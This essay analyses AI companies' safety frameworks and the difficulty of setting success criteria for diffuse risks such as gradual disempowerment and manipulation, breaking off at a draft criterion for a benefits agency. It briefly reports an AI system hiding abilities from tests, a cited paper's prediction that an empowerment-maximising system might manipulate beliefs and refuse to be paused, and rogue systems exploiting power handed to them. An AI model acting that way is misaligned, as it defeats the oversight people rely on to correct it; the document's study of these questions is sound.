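A company with a perfect score might still have missed the most important danger. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes this argument about five frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. The paper is part of a MIRI series in which authors give their own views.

In their safety frameworks, companies list the dangers they can foresee, test for them, and prepare safeguards against them. The list is probably incomplete. The tests show only the least a model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use the model, or the model may hide an ability. A company that follows its framework has therefore dealt with the dangers it noticed, but it can't conclude that the total risk is low.

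Suppose a company keeps the risk from each of five listed threats at 0.1 percent a year, while an unlisted threat carries a risk of 1 percent a year. The total is about 1.5 percent, and two-thirds of it comes from the unlisted threat. Better safeguards against the five listed threats could not bring the total below 1 percent.

Anthropic had promised a compelling case that none of the threats it left out of its commitments posed a substantial risk. It left out highly persuasive models because it didn't understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood threat should be included and assigned more uncertainty. They want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the rate at which tests miss dangers, and the risk they are willing to accept. If the total is too high, the company should stop or explain why it is continuing.

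Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's policy contains the best reply to them, although he didn't write it as one. He doesn't think disaster is almost certain unless the world adopts dramatically better safety measures. If smaller improvements also help, a framework with gaps can be worth having. He believes, for example, that Anthropic's policy made its models much harder to jailbreak for weapons advice. He also expects that people may have to rely on an educated guess about the risk from very advanced AI.

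This is a good reason for keeping an incomplete framework, but not for describing it as complete or for withholding a guess at the risk from unknown dangers. The guess would be rough, but if a company said 0.1 percent and its critics said 20 percent, they could at least look for the assumption they disagreed on.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

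Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to keep the risk from the company's own models at an acceptable level or pause. Anthropic turned its more demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company used to start with strict safeguards and could loosen them if competitors didn't match them, whereas it now starts with its existing safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

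Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem that a developer pausing alone might fall behind less careful ones. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives two more reasons. One is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have badly harmed the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision.

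On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. But an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic had removed the threshold because it was badly designed or because a model was about to cross it.

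The last reason was that Anthropic couldn't reach the required security by itself. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

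Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A runner who tries to beat their own record will probably run faster than one who tries to break the world record. Anthropic now publishes a list of its own such goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and publicly grades its progress. Karnofsky adds that he never expected one company to pause alone, and that pausing while the evidence was ambiguous might look like raising a false alarm.

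An achievable goal can motivate staff, but reaching it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. Karnofsky accepts that he can't choose goals because they are achievable and also derive them from the need to keep absolute risk low. The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy still describe what low risk would require, but the company promises to follow them only under certain conditions. It could therefore meet its own goals while the risk remained high.

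A company has a reason to claim it has met a criterion when failing it would have serious consequences. Anthropic addressed this honesty problem by making the consequences much less severe, but it could instead have asked an outsider to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic later announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that candour is easier when a pause doesn't follow. But this is only one case, and the models had also improved.

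### GovAI's concerns and qualified approval

Williams and Freund, giving their own views in writing for the research organisation GovAI, were initially quite negative about version 3.0. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed governments and the public in a way that a report admitting high risk won't. They also thought other companies might weaken their promises without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believed no company could act alone.

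They became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had kept the old promise and relied on the exception for competitors, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. The new Risk Reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if they cost about the same.

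Their approval depends on how well Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they call "grading its own homework".

### Rules for changing a criterion

Karnofsky thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard. Outsiders need some way to tell good reasons from bad ones, and four rules would help.

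First, a developer should decide in advance what would justify a change and who has to approve it. Anthropic's exception for competitors did part of this, but Anthropic didn't use it for version 3.0. It rewrote the policy to prepare for a situation that, by its own account, had not yet arisen. Karnofsky considered waiting until the exception was needed, but thought a last-minute change would look more like a race to the bottom. He was probably right that it is better to change the policy early than after a model has failed. But this change would have been easier to trust if there had been an agreed procedure for early changes.

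Second, the developer should publish its reasons for the change. Anthropic did this at length and keeps a public log of changes. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several changes at other companies. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a model's ability to double the rate of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. It later replaced the doubling with substantial acceleration "from historical rates". xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August no longer included them.

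Third, the developer should report results under both the old criterion and the new one. Suppose the old criterion let safeguards miss up to 1 percent of attacks, and the new one requires them to delay an attacker by at least 40 days. If a model's safeguards miss 2 percent of attacks but delay an attacker by 50 days, the model passes only because the developer changed the criterion. The new criterion might still be better, but readers should know that the result depends on the change.

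In 2024, for example, Anthropic completed some tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. Because it reported the missed deadline and said the extra days had produced better tests, readers could see that the new rule would have excused the delay and judge the explanation for themselves.

Finally, someone outside the company should judge whether the new criterion protects people at least as well as the old one. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the board approved changes and consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both could question management, but they are part of the company's governance. An outside reviewer could also identify failures that the old criterion would have caught and the new one would miss.

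### Who judges

In most companies, executives still make the final decision. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework let leaders decide without the company's safety advisory group, although the board could reverse their decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval. Anthropic also promises a review by at least one experienced and disinterested outside party at the threshold for automated research, which it has now met.

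The scope of a review matters as much as who carries it out. Anthropic's annual outside check covers whether the company followed its main procedures, so an auditor could confirm that it had published a Risk Report on time without assessing whether the report was right. METR's review was more useful for judging whether a criterion was met because METR examined Anthropic's conclusion, and it disagreed with the company about an early warning threshold.

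Reviewers also need to be free to publish what they find. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI comes closer to such a promise in its agreement with Apollo, under which the company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Governments have some power to check companies' promises. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet specified risk management criteria. California requires large developers' published frameworks to cover the models they use internally. It can fine a developer up to $1 million, about half the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, for each violation of its own framework.

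Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court can check test results against a developer's promise that fewer than 1 percent of attacks will get past its safeguards, but it has much less to enforce if the developer promises only to consider stronger safeguards where appropriate. The threat of a fine therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

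## Why diffuse risks resist a success criterion

A diffuse risk accumulates from many acts that are each tolerable, with no single event or responsible actor. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but some harms could build up while every developer follows its framework. A bank that lets an AI system decide on loans may give its customers quicker answers. But if every bank, court and ministry hands its decisions to AI systems, people may lose the ability to change how they are governed, even though no system malfunctioned and nobody broke a rule.

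### Three diffuse risks

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these systems serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Citizens steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers, who can refuse an order. AI could weaken this influence in stages:

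1. Companies replace workers with AI systems, and those that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages become a smaller share of income, so strikes lose their force and ordinary consumers matter less to companies.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI and depend less on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live off oil, which can afford to be less responsive to their people.
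4. Companies use their growing wealth to win political and cultural support for more automation.

People could be disempowered without anyone intending it, even if every AI system follows its instructions. They might remain rich while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the absolute form, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would help with poverty, but it would also make citizens rely on the government for money just as the government stopped needing them.

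The second case is accumulative existential risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with decisive risk, in which a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence ends or cripples civilisation. In her example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, distrustful populations riot, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

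Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that they become permanent, since most of those economies recovered.

The third case, the erosion of shared knowledge, is also part of Kasirzadeh's scenario. Synthetic material becomes so convincing that courts, journalists and scientists struggle to verify evidence, and people can't be sure that a message from a relative is real. The harm extends beyond those who believe a fake, because genuine evidence also becomes less credible. If one recording in 100 is fake, someone who can't tell the difference can still be 99 percent sure that a given recording is genuine. If forgers produce so many that half are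 fake, that person can be only 50 percent sure, even when the recording is a genuine one of a crime.

### Events and baselines

A criterion for weapons misuse can refer to an attack that kills more than 50 people. Chin notes that gradual loss of control has no such defining event and no single agent behind it. Accumulative risk does end in an event, but a criterion that counted only the final cyberattack would miss most of the danger. The yearly probability of collapse is roughly

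$$P(\text{collapse}) = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{collapse} \mid \text{trigger})$$

Suppose a large cyberattack has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a healthy society would have a 1 percent chance of collapsing as a result. The risk of collapse from such an attack is then 0.02 percent a year. If distrust and unemployment raise the chance of collapse after an attack to 20 percent, the risk rises twentyfold to 0.4 percent a year, even if developers keep a promise to prevent cyberattacks from becoming more likely.

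To measure the weakening itself, planners would need a baseline, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many social systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people. Even the share of American GDP paid to workers, which has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, would be an unreliable baseline. Workers could keep earning 60 percent while AI systems made all the important investment decisions. The share could also fall to 40 percent while people lived comfortably on income from stocks and used their votes as shareholders. Shared knowledge is just as hard to measure against a baseline. If fewer people trust videos than in 2020, they may have lost a useful source of evidence or become sensibly cautious.

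Even a clear change in the data may have several causes. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. Remote work is a rival explanation. Many jobs that AI can do are computer jobs that people can also do from home, and employers may hesitate to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. Wu reported a contrary finding for graduates.

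Suppose a criterion allowed AI to reduce young people's employment in any group of jobs by at most 10 percent. The world would fail to meet it if AI caused the whole employment gap, but would meet it if remote work caused two-thirds of the gap, because AI would then account for only about 6 points. Researchers may eventually settle how much of the gap AI caused, but they would still have to show that fewer jobs for beginners meant less human influence over the economy, since the first could happen without the second.

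### Many developers, each within its limit

A criterion also needs someone to meet it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, wouldn't prevent the harm.

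Gradual disempowerment fits this definition. If one company kept its human managers, its competitors could still automate and take its customers. Kulveit and colleagues likewise warn that if some countries limit AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones where people have the least influence.

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their approach, though they don't claim these risks are unlikely. They explain that the category is much bigger, that each risk in it often needs its own solution, and that a developer has little power over risks that call for new norms or institutions. They also leave out mistakes, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe accidents much less likely than misuse or misalignment.

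These are fair reasons to limit the scope of a technical plan, but they apply equally well to every other developer, so all of them could reasonably leave the same risks to someone else. Shah and colleagues expect some of their technical work to help anyway. For example, if developers can train a model to follow any target, regulators can require it to follow rules that are hard to define precisely. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if each system did exactly what its rules required.

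The frameworks that developers do publish have related gaps. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy and identified six:

- Combined effects: several models, or one model embedded in a larger system, could cause a catastrophe even if each model is below the danger threshold.
- Indirect causes: the policy covered devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which leaves out, for instance, a war that grew out of an AI arms race.
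- Open-ended levels: the policy didn't define its highest safety levels, so developers could put off the hardest safety measures.
- Unexplained thresholds: Anthropic didn't rigorously justify defining a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Limits of red teaming: testers can't try every input or foresee every use.
- Accountability: nothing made a developer answer for rating a dangerous model as safe, which could easily happen if it judged each model in isolation.

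Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Unexplained thresholds and the limits of red teaming are problems for any catastrophic risk. For diffuse risks, combined effects matter most. Dividing an industry-wide limit among developers works when their risks roughly add up, but the effects of automation may multiply one another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI system in public life does 1 unit of damage to human influence by itself, and that each pair does another 0.1 because the two rely on each other's decisions. Ten systems form 45 pairs and do 14.5 units of damage. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and do 39 units. Doubling the number of systems multiplies the damage by 2.7, and developers that tested each system separately would find only 20 of the 39 units.

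Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators to study how AI models interact, but warns against relying on simulators alone because the results may not carry over to the real world. A simulator would also need a model of how people, companies and governments respond to AI, which is harder to build than a model of the software.

### A voluntary handover

Suppose all these measurement problems were solved. People could still disagree about whether a given outcome was a success.

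In a hypothetical country in 2045, AI systems run the companies, the courts, the police and the army. Parliament approved each step, most people have comfortable incomes, and no AI system has ever disobeyed its users or designers. This country meets Carlsmith's safety condition, since he doesn't count a voluntary handover of power as a loss of control. He accepts that the outcome could still be bad, but he thinks discussions of alignment have too often confused the problem of stopping AI systems from seizing power with the problem of making sure that things go well if people give it to them.

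Kulveit and colleagues would worry much more about this country. They would regard it as an enormous loss of human potential if its people could no longer change its direction, even if living standards never fell. A citizen who dislikes politics and enjoys excellent public services might disagree. So might someone who believes that AI systems are moral patients, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, and that such systems deserve a share of political power. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and leaves open whether humanity should eventually hand over its role entirely.

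These people could all agree on every fact about the country. An auditor could tell them whether parliament had approved the handover and whether any system had disobeyed, but could not tell them whether they should be pleased with the result.

Asking whether the handover was really voluntary wouldn't resolve the dispute, because the answer wouldn't change Carlsmith's verdict. A manager who appoints an AI chief executive only to avoid bankruptcy doesn't have much of a choice, but the pressure comes from competitors and the AI system hasn't gone rogue. Carlsmith's definition keeps the engineering problem separate from the political one, which makes it easier to test whether an AI system is safe. But it also means that a developer could meet his safety condition in a future that many people would consider a catastrophe.

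Carlsmith points out that AI systems can misbehave more effectively once people have given them power. For example, a rogue system that already runs the police doesn't need to defeat them. So even someone who cares only about loss of control has a reason to limit voluntary handovers.

### When the warning comes too late

When the risk comes from a weapon, a developer can set its limit well below the level of harm it fears and strengthen its safeguards as the risk approaches that limit. This is harder when the usual indicators improve while the danger grows. Kulveit and colleagues expect that strong economic growth could hide the loss of human influence. They also expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they believe AI will soon replace those skills, possibly before AI systems are ready to do so.

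Suppose a government's ability to run its services without AI falls by 10 percent a year as experienced staff retire and nobody trains replacements. Average income meanwhile grows by 5 percent a year. If the government needs at least half of its original capacity to take back control, it loses that ability in the seventh year, by the end of which capacity is down to 48 percent. Income is then 41 percent higher than at the start, so a government that tracked only income would not notice the problem.

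In this example, the government could have tracked its capacity directly. In practice, planners may not know which capacity matters or how much of it they need. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody can track many small disruptions well enough to predict a collapse. She replies that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring of thresholds and early warning signs. But she leaves the values of those thresholds to later work and lists how to identify the warning signs as an open question. Until both are settled, planners can monitor many things and still not know when to act.

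Temporary improvements would make a success criterion even harder to set. In Kasirzadeh's account, society may partly recover after each disruption while becoming more fragile overall. A government could introduce a reform, see trust in the news rise for two years and declare success, even though the long-term decline had continued.

### Are these wicked problems?

Planners faced similar difficulties long before AI. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) called many social problems "wicked", meaning that they have no definitive solution. Several features of wicked problems are relevant to setting a success criterion, and some apply to diffuse AI risks more than others.

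A wicked problem has no stopping rule, meaning no point at which the work is clearly finished. People working on poverty, for example, can always do more and usually stop because they run out of time or money. The same is true of gradual disempowerment. Work on weapons misuse doesn't end either, because developers have to assess each new model. But a developer can at least show that it has done enough about weapons misuse for this year's model, while nobody has agreed how much human influence is enough to count as preventing gradual disempowerment.

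A wicked problem also has no test that settles whether a solution worked. Developers can hire a red team to attack a model, but a government can't test in advance how its policies will work over the next 30 years. Its warnings can also change the behaviour they predict. If a government warns that citizens are losing influence and voters respond by electing a party that limits AI, that loss may never happen, and critics could claim that the warning was wrong. Smaller parts of the problem can still be tested. For example, a government could switch off the AI systems in one tax office for a week and see whether the staff could still do the work.

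Rittel and Webber also argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good, so policies can't be simply correct or false. The imagined country of 2045 illustrates this. But such disagreement hardly arises over absolute disempowerment, since almost everyone would agree that a society has failed if its people can't afford food. Rittel and Webber allowed that the idea of an optimal solution could make sense under severe qualifications, such as limiting the criterion to the loss of basic necessities. Most people would accept that criterion, but it wouldn't cover a rich population that had lost all its power.

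Finally, they considered each wicked problem essentially unique, much as Shah and colleagues think structural risks often need separate solutions. This seems only partly true of diffuse AI risks. Competition drives companies to replace workers and states to automate their armies, so an agreement that reduced competition might help with both.

Diffuse risks are wicked problems, so nobody can write a complete success criterion for them. Narrower criteria may still be possible for the parts that people can test or agree on.

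### The case for ordinary policy

A sceptic could argue that diffuse risks are ordinary policy problems and don't need an end state. Governments deal with unemployment, pollution and fraud without defining a world in which these problems are solved. A central bank, for example, adjusts interest rates whenever inflation misses its target. Governments could respond to the effects of AI in the same way, by retraining people who lose their jobs, passing stricter laws against fakes, and introducing new taxes if wages fall. Voters could replace a government that handled this badly.

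This approach doesn't require anyone to settle what a good society is. It also lets people adjust as evidence arrives, which is useful when experts disagree about something as basic as why young people aren't being hired.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, partly supports the sceptic, though he does not make this argument himself. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback that makes the risks worse. He argues that society in their scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

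Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but he overstates how much Kulveit and colleagues leave it out. They ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that AI could weaken the means of doing so. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a protest is more dangerous to a government whose police might refuse to break it up. Jedlička's own expectations aren't reassuring either, since he thinks the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict that ordinary policy might struggle to contain.

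The disagreement therefore depends on whether people will keep the power to correct mistakes. They mostly have that power now, so ordinary policy seems a sensible response to a shortage of jobs for beginners. If a retraining scheme fails, the next government can replace it. Similarly, a central bank can miss its inflation target for several years and still recover, but only because it keeps control of interest rates. Ordinary policy is much riskier for a decision that voters couldn't reverse, such as giving AI systems control of the army. Someone who prefers it still has to explain how a government would know, before making such a decision, whether its citizens could later undo it.

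## Criteria proposed for diffuse risks

Researchers, regulators and companies have proposed partial criteria and indicators for human influence, which a government can't observe directly. These measure how much work AI systems do, how quickly people could take that work back, or how carefully companies assessed the effects. A society could meet any of these criteria while people continued to lose influence.

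### Indicators with limits

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. For culture, they would track how much of the most widely consumed content is still made by people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand their laws, and the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security services.

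An indicator becomes a criterion only when someone attaches a limit to it. A parliament might decide, for example, that AI systems should draft no more than 20 percent of new laws, and that new laws should be no harder to read than those of 2020. It could meet both limits and still let an AI system choose the policy, with a human writing it up in plain language.

A set of indicators is harder to manipulate than a single one, but it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a government tracks 20 independent indicators, and each has a 5 percent chance of crossing its limit in a given year through random variation alone. At least one would give a false alarm in about 64 percent of years. If the government waited for ten to cross, it would have very few false alarms but might act too late.

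*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives an example of such data. In a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, the researchers found that assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depend on the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Some users treated the assistant as an authority figure. Conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time in data from user feedback. The researchers don't know why, but one possibility is that different kinds of people began to give feedback.

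A company could adopt the criterion that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations show these patterns. It might meet the limit by training its assistant to end every script with a reminder that the decision is the user's own, even if users kept following the scripts. The study also covers only individuals, whose situations are easier to investigate than those of institutions, so a ministry could hand all its decisions to AI systems without affecting the figure.

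### Conditions that must never lapse

A government could instead require that people always keep certain abilities. Convergence Analysis applies this idea to the whole world by requiring humanity to keep its options open. For a single institution, the criterion might be that people can reverse any delegation of decisions to AI within 90 days. No one would have to decide how much AI is too much, and an auditor could test the criterion by reversing a delegation.

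People could keep the ability to take decisions back from AI systems and never use it. A minister might be free to do so but know that queues would double and voters would be furious. After 20 years, the minister might still have the formal power to take decisions back but be unable to use it in practice.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores building a similar aim into the AI system itself. The system would measure human power and try to increase it sustainably and distribute it fairly. The paper predicts that such a system would sometimes ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and make binding commitments so that people could anticipate its behaviour.

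The paper also predicts that the system might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let people pause it. It could refuse because it calculates that people would be able to achieve less without its help. It would then score well on human power even though people couldn't stop it. The paper doesn't examine people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of politics.

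### Requirements on process

The EU's Code of Practice mostly governs how companies make decisions. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four that all must assess. They must consider, for example, risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power. If measurable tiers don't suit one of these additional risks, a signatory can define other criteria for accepting it. Signatories can gather evidence through surveys and consultations with the public. They must reassess their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model.

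A process criterion for gradual disempowerment might require a company to consult the people affected, assess the effect on public institutions, and publish its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. An auditor could check each step without deciding what a good society is. But every company could follow these steps conscientiously and correctly conclude that its own model makes little difference, even if the combined effect of all their models is large.

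The Code also covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and its chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. The Code might not apply if people lost influence because millions of offices used cheap, ordinary models.

### Speed of recovery and pace of change

A government could also set recovery targets, as emergency planners do. For example, hospitals and courts might have to regain 90 percent of their previous capacity within a week of a major cyberattack. Such targets could limit the chance that a weakened society collapses after a shock, which is the main danger in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario.

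If a hospital recovered from each of ten attacks to 95 percent of the capacity it had just before that attack, it would meet this target every time but end up at about 60 percent of its original capacity. Measuring recovery against a fixed baseline would reveal the decline. The hospital could still recover quickly by installing more AI, though, and become more dependent on it. The target would also miss a decline that happened without any shocks, because it only measures recovery after a shock.

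Limits on the pace of change address slow declines more directly. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists AI progress that outpaces institutions' ability to adapt as a threat. Google's threshold for models that have substantially accelerated AI development triggers stronger security but does not limit the acceleration. A limit might forbid a public agency from handing more than 5 percent of its decisions to AI in any one year.

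An agency could obey that rule and hand over everything within 20 years. The extra time would help only if people used it to check the results and could stop the process when they found a problem.

### How climate policy turns a goal into a budget

Climate policy has a criterion for a harm with billions of contributors. Under the Paris Agreement, governments aim to hold global warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit before warming reaches the limit. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes in November 2026. It projected emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. At that rate, the budget would last about three and a half years.

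Planners then need a path for yearly emissions. dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports the United Nations' estimate that greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 18 percent from their 2025 level by 2030, 45 percent by 2035 and 69 percent by 2040 for warming to be at or below 1.5°C at the end of the century. If CO2 emissions fell in the same proportions, they would still use up the budget of 150 billion tonnes by about the end of 2030. The path therefore depends on exceeding the budget and later removing CO2 from the atmosphere.

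This conversion works because warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted. According to the press article *International in 2026*, this relationship was clear by 2013. The Global Carbon Project's 2025 estimates of the remaining budget were 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. Each extra tenth of a degree allows about 177 billion more tonnes, so a year of emissions at the 2026 rate adds about a fortieth of a degree. A tonne has nearly the same effect whoever emits it, so governments can add up emissions and divide the remaining budget among countries.

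The budget is still uncertain. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C, but only 30 billion for an 83 percent chance. The higher figure didn't change over a year in which people emitted about 42 billion tonnes, because scientists revised their estimate of the warming so far. Governments therefore have to choose how much risk to accept as well as how much warming.

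A measurable target doesn't ensure that anyone meets it. Even if countries carried out all their planned policies, emissions would fall by at most 8 percent by 2030 and 15 percent by 2035.

### A quantity to play the part of carbon

To set a similar budget for human influence over institutions, planners would need a measurable quantity that can be added up and has a stable relationship to the loss of influence. The share of decisions that AI systems make is easy to add up but has no such relationship. An AI system could make 99 percent of a city's decisions by handling all its parking fines, while people kept every important decision. It could also make only 1 percent of the decisions but choose the police chief and set the city's spending.

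The AI share of GDP has the same weakness as the labour share, because people could lose control of the economy without much change in either.

The number of delegations to AI that people can no longer reverse looks more promising as a criterion. Like CO2 in the atmosphere, irreversible delegations accumulate. But their harms don't simply add up, since losing control of both the courts and the police is probably worse than the sum of the two losses. The number can also rise without any new delegation, because an agency can lose the ability to reverse an old one as its experienced staff retire.

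No known quantity meets all the requirements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues list finding the critical thresholds for human influence as a research priority. A government could still choose a budget, but it wouldn't know how much influence people would have left when the budget ran out.

### Limits on harmful manipulation

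Regulators and companies have already set limits for one partly diffuse risk, harmful manipulation. This risk covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It is one of four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess, so companies that sign must set measurable risk tiers for it, as they do for cyberattacks.

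A company that followed these rules should notice if its new model could run a much more effective disinformation campaign than its last one. But the company could easily miss influence that nobody planned. For example, if half a country asked the same few models which politicians to trust, similar answers could change an election.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a more specific threshold, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to the point where severe additional harm is reasonably likely. The threshold comes from version 3.1, which was still the newest in September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

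To measure manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to a comparison group without AI, a group that uses a model with explicit steering, or a group that uses a model without it. Researchers compare participants' attitudes before and after, and observe their behaviour. This method can detect a model that is unusually good at changing people's minds. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than the comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and hadn't reached the alert threshold.

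Experiments of this kind can miss small effects on many people. If a model changed the votes of 1 percent of its users, researchers would probably overlook the effect in a trial with 1,000 people in each group, because chance alone often produces a difference of 2 percentage points. But the same effect would change 100,000 votes if 10 million voters used the model.

Google's threshold also excludes what Google calls process harms, in which manipulation bypasses people's reasoning and so weakens their control over their own decisions. These harms are among the most important for gradual disempowerment. The threshold counts only outcome harms, such as financial loss or damage to democracy, so a model that led millions of people to stop thinking for themselves but gave them good advice might never reach it.

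A capability threshold also covers only a model's ability to persuade people, not how often it tries. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that in August 2025, four leading models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. Google DeepMind's experiments do measure how often models try to persuade.

Version 3.1 introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm from weapons and from misalignment, but not from manipulation. Google also reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself, so it doesn't recommend very costly security for models capable of manipulation. This argument is fair for stolen models, because people have more time to respond to a theft when the harm is slow. It is weaker for diffuse harm, because people may not notice harm that builds slowly.

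Google continues to test for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a long assessment against the threshold. But the report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections for cyberattacks and weapons and none for manipulation.

### A draft criterion for a benefits agency

In public administration, a criterion could focus on whether people can still take decisions back. A version for an agency that pays welfare benefits might read:

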